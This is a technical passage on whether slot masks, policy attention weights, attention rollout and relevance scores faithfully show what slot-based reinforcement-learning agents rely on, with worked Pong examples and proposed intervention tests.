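
For an agent, the encoder map is more relevant than the decoder's masks, because the policy receives the slots but not the decoder's output. The encoder map is still incomplete. It usually shows only the last attention iteration, but the slot's content also depends on earlier iterations, whose maps can mix several objects.

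### Three policies with the same masks

Suppose a designer trains an encoder on images of the game, freezes it, and connects three policies to it in turn. One has learned to play well, one has random weights, and one always moves up, regardless of the slots it receives. The designer gives all three agents the same frame and the same random starting vectors for the slots.

The encoder does the same computation for all three agents, so their encoder maps and decoder masks are identical. But their reliance on the slots differs greatly. The policy that always moves up has zero reliance on every slot, while the trained policy must rely on something in the slots to win.

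Masks alone therefore can't show what such an agent attends to. Two agents with the same frozen encoder would produce the same masks for the same frame, even if one followed the ball and the other followed the opponent's paddle.

The masks in videos of two different policies would differ because the policies lead to different frames, but a viewer could see that difference without any slots. With a video encoder such as SAVi, comparing the masks on the same frame also requires the same earlier frames, because the encoder carries slots over from them.

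Freezing the encoder is common in practice. ObjectZero and COMET both do it, and Donninelli and Panizon mention Causal-JEPA and Slot-JEPA, two recent world models that also do. In the imitation study by Li and colleagues, the robot arm's encoder was trained on photographs, and its masks for a given camera image would be the same if no robot policy had been trained.

The masks are still useful for checking the encoder. If no slot covers the ball, or one slot covers the ball and half the screen, the designer knows to investigate the encoder before blaming the policy.

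The way slot attention assigns locations supports the same conclusion. The softmax over slots, as Locatello and colleagues note, "prevents the attention mechanism from ignoring parts of the input", so the score display in Pong gets a colour in the slot masks even if the policy never uses it.

### When reward also trains the encoder

The masks can depend on the policy's training if the reward also trains the encoder. This was the case for the two agents without a decoder that Vakhitov and colleagues compared with ObjectZero. If agents trained this way learned different strategies, they could have different masks for the same frame. Locatello and colleagues describe the specialisation of slots as "implicit and fully driven by the downstream task", so when that task is a game, the masks may contain some information about what helped the agent play it.

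It is hard to tell from slot masks what an agent's strategy relies on. If the encoder is trained on reconstruction as well as reward, an object may have its own slot only because this helps reconstruct the image. Masks also vary with the random seed, so a difference between two agents' masks may have nothing to do with their strategies. It would help to compare several runs of each strategy, and to compare the masks before and after training on reward begins to update the encoder. Even then, the masks would reflect what was useful throughout training, which may not be what determined the action in a particular frame.

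GOLeWM shows that masks can change with little effect on behaviour, although it is trained on prediction, not reward. Donninelli and Panizon trained a version in which the error in predicting the next slots did not update the encoder. The masks in their example image became less distinct, but planning success fell only from 98.3% to 97.7%, with one training run per version.

### The argument for inspectability

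A better argument combines the masks with policy attention. It needs four premises:

- Each slot corresponds to an object that a person can recognise.
- Each slot holds information only about the region in its map.
- The policy receives nothing except the slots.
- The weight that the policy places on a slot measures how much the policy uses it.

If all four were true, a designer could shade each region by the policy's attention weight on its slot, and the picture would show how much the agent relied on each object. The three policies don't refute this argument, because their policy attention can differ even though their masks are identical.

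Locatello and colleagues made a more cautious claim when they introduced slot attention. They recommended the attention masks as a way to see how the input features are distributed across the slots, which is a claim about the encoder. They wrote that more work was required on whether attention weights explain the network's predictions, especially when people cannot interpret the input features. They still expected the masks to help with debugging and to be a step towards more transparent predictions.

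### Does each slot correspond to a recognisable object?

In simple scenes, slots often correspond to objects, but bleeding, stripes, split objects and merged objects are common enough that a designer has to check for them. Results also vary between training runs. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, Donninelli and Panizon found that a slot highlighted the cube in all three runs of GOLeWM, but the regions for the gripper, arm and background differed from run to run.

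These failures make a slot's map harder to interpret, but a viewer can usually see them. For instance, if one slot covers both paddles, its map shows both. Information that enters a slot from outside its region is a bigger problem because the map doesn't show it.

### Does a slot hold information only about its region?

A slot can contain information about objects other than the one it represents. Brady and colleagues detected this in their models by training small networks to predict each object's properties from each slot.

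The decoder presumably ignores this extra information, which would explain why the masks can look clean anyway. But a policy is a different network with a different objective, so it could use what the decoder ignores. Making the decoder draw each pixel from a single slot did not reliably keep the extra information out of the slots. Models that came closer to this one-slot-per-pixel decoding still had information about other objects in their slots.

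The GOLeWM diagnostics give an example from the Two-Room task, in which an agent moves through a doorway between two rooms. The model has two slots. One follows the agent and accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance in the slot vectors. The other barely changes from frame to frame, with a variance of less than 0.01, compared with 44 to 51 for the agent's slot.

Donninelli and Panizon then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of a slot's entries, to predict the agent's position. The probe's predictions from the nearly constant slot had correlations of 0.794, 0.876 and 0.950 with the true position in three training runs, which correspond to 63%, 77% and 90% of the variation in position. The slot therefore contained information about the agent, although a viewer could reasonably have assumed otherwise after seeing that it covered the background and hardly changed.

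This can happen even when the regions are perfect. Suppose the agent fills one of 81 locations and the other slot covers the remaining 80. The encoder adds a position code to every location, and slot attention averages the codes over the slot's region. If the agent is four columns to the right of centre, the average position of the other 80 locations is 4/80, or 0.05 columns, to the left of centre. The average moves in proportion to the agent's position, but only an eightieth as far. A linear probe can recover the agent's position by applying a large weight. Donninelli and Panizon did not test this explanation, but it would account for a signal that is tiny but still easy to read.

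Leakage can also come from the features. A convolutional network computes the feature vector at each location from a surrounding patch of the image, called its receptive field. GOLeWM's encoder has four convolutional layers with 5-by-5 filters, and the second layer moves its filter two pixels at a time. The receptive field therefore grows from 5 pixels wide to 9, 17 and then 25. The feature vector at a background location 10 pixels away from a small object can therefore depend on the object. When the background slot averages that vector with the rest, it takes in information about the object.

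The images in GOLeWM are 192 pixels wide, so its receptive fields are fairly local. The pre-trained networks behind DINOSAUR and SPOT are usually vision transformers, in which every patch can exchange information with every other in each layer. A feature vector in such a network can depend on the whole image, so the map shows the vector's location but not where all its information came from.

More mixing can happen after slot attention, for example in SAVi's predictor or in the transformer that COMET applies to its slots.

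GOLeWM's results on PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped block, show how widely information can spread. For one training run, the table gives correlations between the true positions and those predicted by two probes. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

| Region covered by the slot | Share of variance | Pusher's position, linear / nonlinear | Block's position, linear / nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
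| Background | under 0.01% | 0.676 / 0.966 | 0.884 / 0.986 |
| Pusher | 35.3% | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.873 / 0.917 |
| Part of the block | 4.1% | 0.915 / 0.967 | 0.963 / 0.984 |
| Block | 60.6% | 0.688 / 0.708 | 0.999 / 0.999 |

Some of these correlations could arise without leakage. The pusher spends much of its time near the block, so a slot that contained only the pusher's position would still partly predict the block's. Brady and colleagues point out that when objects are statistically related, even perfectly separate slots predict each other's objects. The GOLeWM tables don't include a fair baseline, which would be how well the pusher's true position predicts the block's. Two-Room is cleaner evidence because only the agent moves.

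A successful probe shows that information is available, but not that a policy uses it. A policy in Two-Room would probably learn to use the strong signal in the agent's slot and ignore the faint one. In Pong, though, a policy might get the ball's position from another slot. Deleting the ball's slot would then have less effect than the picture suggests.

### Does the policy receive nothing except the slots?

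This is the easiest of the four premises to check, because the agent's design shows whether it is true. It is true of strict slot-based agents, though their policies may also use slots from earlier frames and fixed facts stored in their weights.

If the policy receives image information only through the slots, it can't use anything that leaves no trace in them. But the masks alone don't show whether the ball has left a trace, because a ball with no region of its own may still affect the background slot. A reconstruction without the ball doesn't prove that the slots contain no information about it, since the decoder may ignore some of what they contain. Moving the ball and checking whether any slot vector changes is a better test.

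### Does the weight on a slot measure its use?

Suppose the policy reads three slots, which hold the ball, the opponent's paddle and the background, with attention weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At full weight, the ball's slot would add +6 to the score for "up", the paddle's slot would add −1, and the background's slot would add 0. The agent moves up if the total is positive and down if it is negative. The total is

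0.1 × 6 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.6 × 0 = 0.3,

so the agent moves up. A picture of the weights would highlight the background most and the ball least.

Now suppose a researcher deletes one slot at a time and rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to 1 again.

| Slot deleted | Weights on the remaining slots | Score for "up" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ball 0.10, paddle 0.30, background 0.60 | 0.30 | Up |
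| Background | ball 0.25, paddle 0.75 | 0.75 | Up |
| Paddle | ball 0.14, background 0.86 | 0.86 | Up |
| Ball | paddle 0.33, background 0.67 | −0.33 | Down |

Deleting the slot with the largest policy attention weight can leave the action unchanged, while deleting the slot with the smallest weight can reverse it. The weight only sets how much of a slot's value vector enters the sum. The effect on the action also depends on what the vector contains and how the rest of the network uses it.

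A trained policy could plausibly end up with weights like these. The softmax requires them to sum to 1, so when the policy needs only a little weight on the ball and the paddle, the rest must go to other slots. Putting it on a background slot that adds nothing to the score is harmless.

In this example, multiplying each weight by its slot's contribution gives 0.6, −0.3 and 0, which is a much better guide to the decision. This simple correction doesn't work for most policies, because they pass the weighted sum through further nonlinear layers, and many let the slots exchange information before that. A slot can also affect the action by changing the weights on other slots, even if its own weight is low.

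Relevance scores have the same limitation. They scale the weights, but a slot with a high score may still contribute nothing to the choice between "up" and "down".

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had a well-known dispute about this in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined networks that read a text, assign attention weights to its words and then make a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Most of these networks used a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word that can depend on every other word in the text.

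They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which describes how the output responds to a tiny change in the word, and the change in output when the word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had a τ of about 0.37 with the gradient measure and 0.3 with the removal measure. On a task of distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, both values were below 0.15. The gradient and removal measures generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

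Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but alternative weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review typically changed the output by only 0.006. They concluded that people should not use a picture of attention weights to say which words were responsible for a prediction.

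The three-slot example has the same property. Weights of 0.15 on the ball, 0.6 on the paddle and 0.25 on the background give 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is the original score. A picture of these weights would highlight the paddle.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but objected to their search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with a component that is trained together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text. Their search showed that other weights could produce the same output, but not that any trained model would use them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one explanation among several, so a second explanation does not make it false.

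The simplest test proposed in "Attention is not not Explanation" gives every word the same attention weight. On one news task, this lowered accuracy (measured by the F1 score, where 1 is perfect) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights hardly mattered there and could not explain much. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, accuracy fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Another test used the learned weights in a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the learned weights and 0.863 with equal weights, so the learned weights evidently contained information about which words were useful.

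Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. The models succeeded, although their weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search. When the simpler network used these alternative weights on film reviews, its score fell to 0.700. They concluded that attention learns something meaningful, but that their results should caution anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in it.

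The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the dispute and separates plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence mainly supports attention as a plausible explanation and a source of useful clues. A designer who says a picture shows what a Pong agent relies on is claiming faithfulness, and neither side thinks attention weights are enough to establish that.

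*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gave language models questions with an instruction not to produce a particular target. The models placed nearly the same share of their attention on the mention of the target whether they produced it anyway (about 1.1%) or obeyed (1.2%). The paper describes attention weights as "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use".

Jain and Wallace (2019) also tested a simple encoder that processed each word separately. Its attention weights agreed much better with the gradient measure, with a τ of about 0.65 on film reviews. They suspect that the recurrent encoder did worse because it mixed the words together before attention was applied. None of these experiments involved slots, but by analogy, this result suggests that policy attention should be a better guide to what the policy relies on when slots contain little information about each other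 and the policy reads them in a single layer than in an agent like COMET, where a transformer mixes the slots first.

Removing one slot at a time can also miss reliance. Kadem and Zheng note that if two components do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, while removing both has a large one. Pong's scripted opponent follows the ball, so a policy could learn to use either the ball or the opponent's paddle. That policy might play almost the same with one of those two slots removed, but fail with both removed.

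## What has been seen inside slot-based agents

Researchers have published pictures of attention from several slot-based agents. In most of these pictures, the bright regions cover objects that a person playing the game would also watch. The pictures differ in what they plot, and nearly all show a few example frames.

### The Crafter agents of 2022

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent sees a small part of the map from above, with its health and inventory at the bottom of the screen. It earns rewards for 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained two attention-based agents to play it.

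In OC-SA, a learned token attends to patches of the image. In OC-CA, eight slots attend either to patches or to single pixels, and the policy receives the average of the slots. Vakhitov and colleagues later compared both agents with ObjectZero. OC-SA has no slots, and the slots in OC-CA do not compete for locations, although *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes both agents as using slot attention. When Stanić and colleagues added competition to OC-CA, its Crafter score, which combines the success rates for all the achievements, fell from 10.0 to 7.1.

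Most of Stanić and colleagues' pictures come from a single OC-SA agent and show it collecting wood, building a table, making weapons and fighting a zombie. The attention stays on a nearby tree until the agent has collected it, then moves to the wood in the inventory. In the fight, the token hardly attends to the zombie at first, but does so more as the zombie comes closer. Stanić and colleagues suggest that the zombie was still too far away, which is plausible, but the same picture would also fit an agent that was slow to detect the zombie.

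Another picture shows the attention of one of the weaker agents, the version of OC-CA that attends to single pixels. Its attention falls on sensible objects (zombies, trees, water and the inventory), but it scored only 6.9, compared with 10.0 for the best version with fixed patches. Stanić and colleagues suspect that the pixel version first has to learn which pixels belong to an object, whereas a fixed grid suits Crafter because its objects are all the same size. The choice of grid also matters, since a version with overlapping patches scored 6.2.

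Stanić and colleagues call the policies interpretable and say that they "match our game-play intuitions". This makes the maps plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful. The paper also reports a more informative test on other agents. Agents without memory could unlock most of the achievements, and the researchers guessed that these agents used the inventory display to track their progress. Removing the display lowered the score of a convolutional agent without memory from 10.3 to 6.9. The paper reports no such test for OC-SA or OC-CA, so the bright inventory in those agents' maps remains unexplained.

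### Attention rollout

Later agents process their slots with several transformer layers, which makes it harder to plot which slots they attend to. Slots exchange information in the early layers, so by the last layer the vector that started as the ball's slot may contain mostly information about a paddle. The last layer's weights show how much the output token takes from each vector, but not which slots that information came from.

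Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original inputs. In each layer, a token keeps its old content and adds what it gathers from other tokens by attention. Rollout assumes that the old and new content count equally:

A(l) = ½ W(l) + ½ I,

where W(l) holds the attention weights in layer l, averaged over the attention heads, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the content that each token keeps. Rollout then multiplies the layers together:

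Ã(l) = A(l) Ã(l−1), starting from Ã(1) = A(1).

The strength of a route from an input to the output token is the product of the weights along it, and rollout adds up the strengths of all these routes.

Suppose a Pong policy has two layers. In the first, the ball's slot puts a weight of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on the opponent's paddle, while the paddle's slot and the output token attend only to themselves. After this layer, rollout treats the ball's vector as 60% ball and 40% paddle. In the second layer, the output token puts 0.9 on the ball's vector and 0.1 on the paddle's. Rollout halves these weights to 0.45 and 0.05. The ball's total is then 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, and the paddle's is 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.23. As shares of the slots' total, these are 54% and 46%, compared with 90% and 10% from the last layer's weights alone.

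Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time, ranked the words by how much the prediction changed, and compared that ranking with the ranking by attention. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's weights and 0.71 for rollout. But on a larger model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, hardly better than the 0.09 for ordinary attention weights.

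Even in the verb task, rollout could highlight distractors. In a sentence that began with "the article on" and a plural noun, the model correctly based its answer on "article", and changing that word to "articles" flipped the answer. Rollout gave fairly high weights to both "article" and the plural noun.

Evidence from image models is also mixed. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested maps by deleting the regions they ranked highest, where a lower score means a more faithful map. On one set of images, rollout scored 0.21, the last layer's attention 0.37, and a random map 0.48. On another set, rollout again scored better than the last layer's attention, but both did worse than RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

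Some of rollout's weaknesses arise because its formula uses only attention weights. If someone replaced the final part of a Pong policy with one that always chose "up", the agent would no longer rely on any slot, but the rollout map would stay the same. Rollout also gives one map for all actions, so it can't separate evidence for "up" from evidence for "down". *AtMan* (2023) likewise notes that rollout disregards the distribution of outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an alternative, relevance propagation, which starts from the score for a particular output and traces it back through the attention and the other layers.

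Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. They designed it for models in which every token can attend to every other. If tokens can attend only to earlier ones, rollout is biased towards the start of the sequence, and they recommend correcting for this.

### SOLD and the hidden goal marker

Mosbach and colleagues used attention rollout to inspect SOLD, the robot-arm agent whose policy reads the whole history of slots. They traced the attention of the actor's output token back to each slot, multiplied the result by the slot's mask, and laid it over the reconstructed frames.

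Their main picture shows one episode in which the robot has to push a green cube to a place marked by a red sphere. Attention falls mainly on the robot and the cube, and the distractor blocks are ignored in every frame shown. By the latest frame, the red sphere has been out of sight for 15 steps. The output token still attends to the sphere's slot from the last frame in which it was visible, even though ALiBi penalizes older slots.

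In a second picture, from an episode of picking up a block, the gripper and the block in the current frame get the most attention. The red sphere is mostly hidden by then, and the output token again attends to earlier frames that showed it clearly.

The attention to the hidden sphere is the most interesting observation in these pictures, and it is reasonable evidence that the output token retrieves information from the sphere's old slot. SOLD's tokens can attend only to the current and earlier steps, so rollout's bias towards the start of a sequence could exaggerate the importance of old slots. But this bias should favour every slot in an old frame, including the distractors, so it doesn't easily explain why the sphere stands out.

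It is weaker evidence that the robot's movement depends on that slot. SOLD's encoder carries slots over from frame to frame, so a current slot may still hold the hidden sphere's position. If so, deleting the old slot might have little effect on the movement.

Mosbach and colleagues present the main picture as evidence that SOLD's better relational reasoning goes together with a focus on relevant objects, but both pictures come from tasks in which colour alone identifies the right block. A picture from one of the odd-one-out tasks, where SOLD had its largest advantage, would be more direct evidence about relational reasoning.

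They also say the sharp masks show that each slot isolates information about its own object. This does not follow, because a slot can contain information from outside its mask, as the probes of GOLeWM's slots suggest.

### STICA with and without its special parts

For STICA, the agent whose attention depends on relevance scores, Nishimoto and Matsubara plotted the attention weights and not the scores themselves. They averaged the weight from each slot to the target token over the attention layers. If Aₖ is this average for slot k and M̃ₖ is the slot's decoder mask, the brightness of the picture is

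Σₖ M̃ₖ Aₖ.

Unlike rollout, this average counts only direct attention from the target token to each slot. Information that reaches the target through another slot doesn't count towards the slot it came from, which could matter in a network with ten layers.

In the pictures, the value network attends almost only to the object that brings the reward, such as the green button. The policy network also attends mostly to this object but gives some weight to others. Nishimoto and Matsubara find this reasonable because choosing a movement requires information about obstacles too.

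The paper also shows maps for randomly chosen frames, which leaves less room for cherry-picking. One of these frames contains only three objects, so two of the five slots hold pieces of the horizon. STICA's policy ignores the horizon, while a version trained without the relevance scores attends to it. A version trained without the separate background vector attends to the whole scene.

STICA's design itself produces part of the contrast in these comparisons, so they support the design less strongly than they appear to. The plotted weights seem to include the relevance scores already. If so, a slot with a low score will look dark even when its original attention weight was high.

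The background comparison has a similar problem, because the sum above leaves out the background's mask. Where that mask is 0.97, the slots' masks add up to only 0.03, so the picture must be dark there whatever the policy does. In the version without a background vector, the slots have to cover every pixel, so the background can appear bright.

Better-looking maps also do not always mean higher returns. Removing the background vector made the maps look worse than removing the relevance scores did, but it hurt the agent's returns less. Nishimoto and Matsubara suggest that the networks without a background vector "accidentally exploit" the background and so make inappropriate decisions. Alternatively, the background slot may get a lot of attention but contribute little to the action, as in the three-slot Pong example.

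The paper's introduction describes the pictures as "human-interpretable causal influences", although Nishimoto and Matsubara use "causality" to mean only dependency between tokens. In their experiment without the relevance scores, they train a new agent for each version. The results show that the scores help the agent learn, but not whether a high score on a slot means that the trained agent relies on it.

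### COMET's relevance scores

COMET's pictures do show relevance scores. For all eight tasks, the paper's appendix follows a sequence of frames and prints each slot's score above its encoder attention map, with separate scores for the policy and the value. The captions compare the scores with what a person would expect:

| Task | Scores for the value | Scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Object Goal | Agent highest at every step | Agent highest at most steps |
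| Object Interaction | Agent and target generally high, but a background object scores higher near the end | No ranking stated |
| Object Comparison | Target highest at most steps, some other objects above the agent | Target highest at most steps, some other objects above the agent |
| Property Comparison | Agent and target wrongly scored relative to other objects | Target highest at most steps |
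| Object Reaching | No ranking stated | Target and the agent's several slots highest |
| Block Lifting | Target and agent highest at most steps | Target and agent highest at most steps |
| Cube Pushing | Target and agent highest at most steps | Target and agent highest at most steps |
| Defend the Line | Agent and monsters high, but also a background object | Agent and monsters high, but also a background object |

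The scores match expectations in most of the sequences, but mistakes are more common than the main text suggests. The main text uses Property Comparison as an example of a task where COMET identifies the relevant objects accurately, yet according to the appendix, the value scores in that task are wrong.

Some of the mistakes may start in the encoder. In another sequence from Object Interaction, the objects came close together near the end, and the encoder's slots became inconsistent with those from earlier frames. If this also happened in the sequence with the scores, the background object's high score might be due to an inconsistent slot.

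If the scores are meant to show what the agent uses, a high score for a background object could be accurate, even though the captions call it incorrect because the object should not matter in the game. The agent may rely on the object anyway. COMET's slots also exchange information before they are scored, so a slot whose map covers the background might contain useful information about a monster. The only way to tell is to change the slot and see what the agent does.

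A score that looks right can also be hard to interpret. In Object Goal, the agent has to move towards a blue square, and the agent's own slot gets the highest score. The correct direction depends on the agent's position relative to the square, so moving the agent one way changes it in the same way as moving the square the same distance the opposite way. The higher score therefore probably doesn't mean that the agent's position matters more.

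Neither set of scores fully describes COMET's decisions, because COMET also searches through predicted futures. An object could affect the choice through the world model's predictions even if the policy gave the object's current slot a low score.

*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* does not present the scores as measured causal effects. It also does not test COMET without the scores, so their contribution to the agent's performance is unknown.

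### Which quantity each study shows

The next table also includes the robot arm that Li and colleagues trained by imitation and GOLeWM, which plans with a learned world model. Neither uses ordinary reinforcement learning.

| System | What the pictures show | Kind of evidence | Frames shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC-SA | Attention from a learned token to image patches | Policy attention | Four sequences from one agent, described as representative |
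| OC-CA, pixel version | Attention from slots to pixels | Encoder attention | A few frames, selection not explained |
| SOLD | Attention rollout multiplied by slot masks | Policy attention and masks | One sequence from each of two tasks, selection not explained |
| STICA | Average attention multiplied by decoder masks | Policy attention and masks | Example frames and a set of random frames |
| COMET | Relevance scores above encoder maps | Relevance scores and masks | One sequence per task and network, selection not explained |
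| Imitation-trained robot arm | Slot masks | Masks | Frames from "clean episodes" |
| GOLeWM | Encoder attention maps | Masks | The same frames for three training runs |

None of these pictures measures what the agent relies on. The relevance scores can reveal more about the policy than masks can, because they come from inside it and directly scale its attention. But they are still part of the agent's calculation, not a test of its behaviour.

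The choice of frames matters because slots fail in particular situations, such as when objects touch or hide one another. Li and colleagues show masks from clean episodes, although they found that the main problem on their harder task was the arm hiding the cube. Donninelli and Panizon are more cautious. They compare three training runs on the same frames and say these examples can't establish whether the quality of the attention maps correlates with planning success.

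Designs without slot attention have similar limitations. *FLEET* (2026) plots the attention of four learned tokens over one episode of a simulated car race and suggests that two of them help the agent estimate the curve of the track. Each token's map has its own brightness scale, so brightness can't be compared across maps. The paper's account of how the tokens help with steering is an inference from where they attend.

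### The closest tests of reliance

No published study seems to have changed individual slots in a trained slot-attention reinforcement learning agent and measured the effect on its actions, though studies of other systems have done something similar.

*Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tested a model that predicts the outcome of physical events in videos. Masking the slot for the target object reduced the model's accuracy from 71.8% to 63.3%, while masking the slot for an irrelevant object reduced it only to 70.9%. The model's predictions therefore depended more on the target's slot, as the designers intended.

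In the same experiment, AUROC, a second measure for which random guessing gives 0.5, fell from 0.796 to 0.739 without the most important slot. The model therefore kept about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. The remaining slots might have contained information about the target, or the rest of the scene might have been enough to make a fair guess. The model only predicts events, so the result doesn't show how an agent chooses actions.

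*CondenseVLA* (2026) set the slots of a working robot policy to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the robot still succeeded at its tasks. Removing one particular slot reduced the success rate the most, while removing some others had little effect, which the paper interprets as partial redundancy. But these slots summarise the robot's recent history and do not represent objects, and the test covered only one trained policy. A slot full of zeros may also be unlike anything in the policy's training data, so the unfamiliar input could have caused part of the drop.

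*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) trained a linear probe on each slot to predict the action, in order to find the slots that matter for control. With up to eight slots, one slot predicted the action much better than the rest. The researchers then trained new policies to copy behaviour from selected slots, and only the policies that used top-ranked slots had any success. This shows which slots contain enough information to learn from, but a policy that receives all the slots might use them differently.

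There also appears to be no published study of whether seeing an agent's slots helps people predict what the agent will do. The closest is a survey in which Greydanus and colleagues showed students saliency maps of agents without slots, but did not ask the students to predict what the agents would do next.

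## Testing whether a slot map is faithful by intervening

A picture of a Pong agent's policy attention becomes evidence when someone uses it to make a prediction that could fail, then tests that prediction by experiment. For example, if the ball's slot is bright and the score's slot is dark, changing the ball's slot should affect the agent's action more than changing the score's slot.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the explanation correctly predicts how the output changes when someone intervenes:

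|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where Δ is the observed change, Δ̂ is the change that the explanation implies, and ξ is a tolerance set by the researcher. Validity means that training prepared the model for interventions of this kind. Otherwise, a large change may only show that the model reacts oddly to unfamiliar input.

Madsen and colleagues built a language model that learns by filling in masked words, so replacing a word with the mask gives it the kind of input it was trained on. A Pong policy that received five slots in every training frame has no comparable way to represent a missing ball.

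Agreement is also hard to test with policy attention, because a weight of 0.50 does not imply how much the action should change. A researcher can fit a scale from weights to action changes on one set of frames and test it on another, or use a weaker test of whether slots with more attention also affect the action more.

### A hypothetical comparison

Suppose a policy reads four slots. A researcher replaces the content of each slot in turn and measures how much the action probabilities change.

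| Slot | Policy attention | Measured action change | Rank by attention | Rank by change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1 | 3 |
| Ball | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| Opponent's paddle | 0.15 | 0.35 | 3 | 2 |
| Score | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings. With n slots and a difference d between the two ranks of each slot, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (4 × 15) = 0.4.

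A correlation of 0.4 in a single frame is almost no evidence either way about whether the map is faithful. Four slots can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 9 of those give a correlation of at least 0.4, so a random ranking would do this well more than a third of the time. The researcher would have to look at many frames.

The correlation also doesn't reveal the map's worst error, which is that the brightest slot hardly affects the action. Much of the correlation comes from the map correctly ranking the score display last. A study should therefore report the measured changes along with the correlation.

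### Deleting a slot

The simplest intervention is to delete a slot from the policy's input and run the policy again. A transformer accepts any number of slots, so the researcher can leave one out. An MLP expects a fixed number of inputs, so the researcher has to fill the gap, usually with zeros.

If the action stays the same over many frames, the policy evidently doesn't need that slot as long as it has the others. A change in the action is harder to interpret, because the policy may have needed the slot's content or may be reacting to an input unlike any in its training. Kadem and Zheng describe the same problem in language models, where setting a component's output to zero can produce internal states that never occur in normal use.

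Deleting a slot can also change the policy's output when the slot's content contributed nothing, because the softmax shifts its attention weight to the other slots. In the earlier three-slot example, this shift alone raised the score for "up" from 0.30 to 0.75 when the background slot was deleted. If "down" has a score of 0, the probability of moving up rises from 57% to 68%, and a researcher would wrongly infer some reliance on the background slot. To avoid this, the researcher could keep the original weights and remove only the slot's value vector from the sum, although this works cleanly only when the policy has a single attention layer.

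One way to make deletion valid is to hide slots at random during training. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) tested something similar on world models, hiding zero, one or two slots at each training step and having the model predict them from the rest. A policy could also be trained with missing slots, but this would encourage it to rely on several slots instead of a few, so the test results would apply to a different agent from one trained in the usual way.

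### Replacing a slot

The researcher can replace the ball's slot with the ball's slot from a frame where the ball was somewhere else, instead of deleting it. The policy still receives the usual number of slots, each of a kind it has seen. If the paddle then moves towards the new position, the result shows the direction of the effect that the slot's content has on the policy, as well as its size.

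The combination of slots may still be unfamiliar to the agent. Pong's opponent follows the ball, so a ball at the top of the screen with the opponent's paddle at the bottom is very rare in training. The researcher can choose replacement frames in which the ball has moved only slightly, but then the correct action may not change.

Another option is to use the average slot from the training data. *SCULPT-VLA* (2026) ran a similar test on a real robot arm whose policy contains three groups of vectors, describing the current subtask, the scene's layout and how the scene is changing. These vectors are not object slots, but the test shows how such an experiment works. Each row gives success at collecting fruit over 90 attempts per condition.

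| Vectors replaced by their averages | Familiar conditions | Altered conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Subtask | 54.4% | 28.9% |
| Spatial layout | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Change over time | 65.6% | 42.2% |
| All three | 15.6% | 5.6% |

Under familiar conditions, replacing the three groups one at a time lowered success by a total of about 47 points, while replacing all three together lowered it by 64. Testing each group separately therefore understated how much the policy depended on the groups.

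The same study also trained new policies on a set of simulated tasks, leaving out one group at a time. Leaving out the spatial group hurt performance most, whereas replacing it in the trained robot policy hurt least. These results do not contradict each other, because the tasks were different. Replacement also tests whether an existing policy uses a group, whereas a policy trained without the group can learn to compensate.

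An average is a poor replacement for an object slot unless the researcher first matches slots by object. Slot 2 may hold the ball in one frame and the score in the next, so its average would mix the two. Even an average over ball slots alone may not correspond to a ball at any position.

Matching is just as important when the replacement comes from a single frame. If the researcher copies slot 2 from a frame where it holds the score, the policy receives two score slots and no ball slot. Any change in the action would be little evidence of how the ball's position affects it.

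Leakage between slots can make the measured effect too small or too large. If the background slot contains a trace of the ball's old position, the policy may respond less to the replacement ball slot. If the replacement contains a trace of the paddle's position in the other frame, swapping it in also changes the paddle information. Probing each slot can detect both kinds of leakage.

### Moving the object itself

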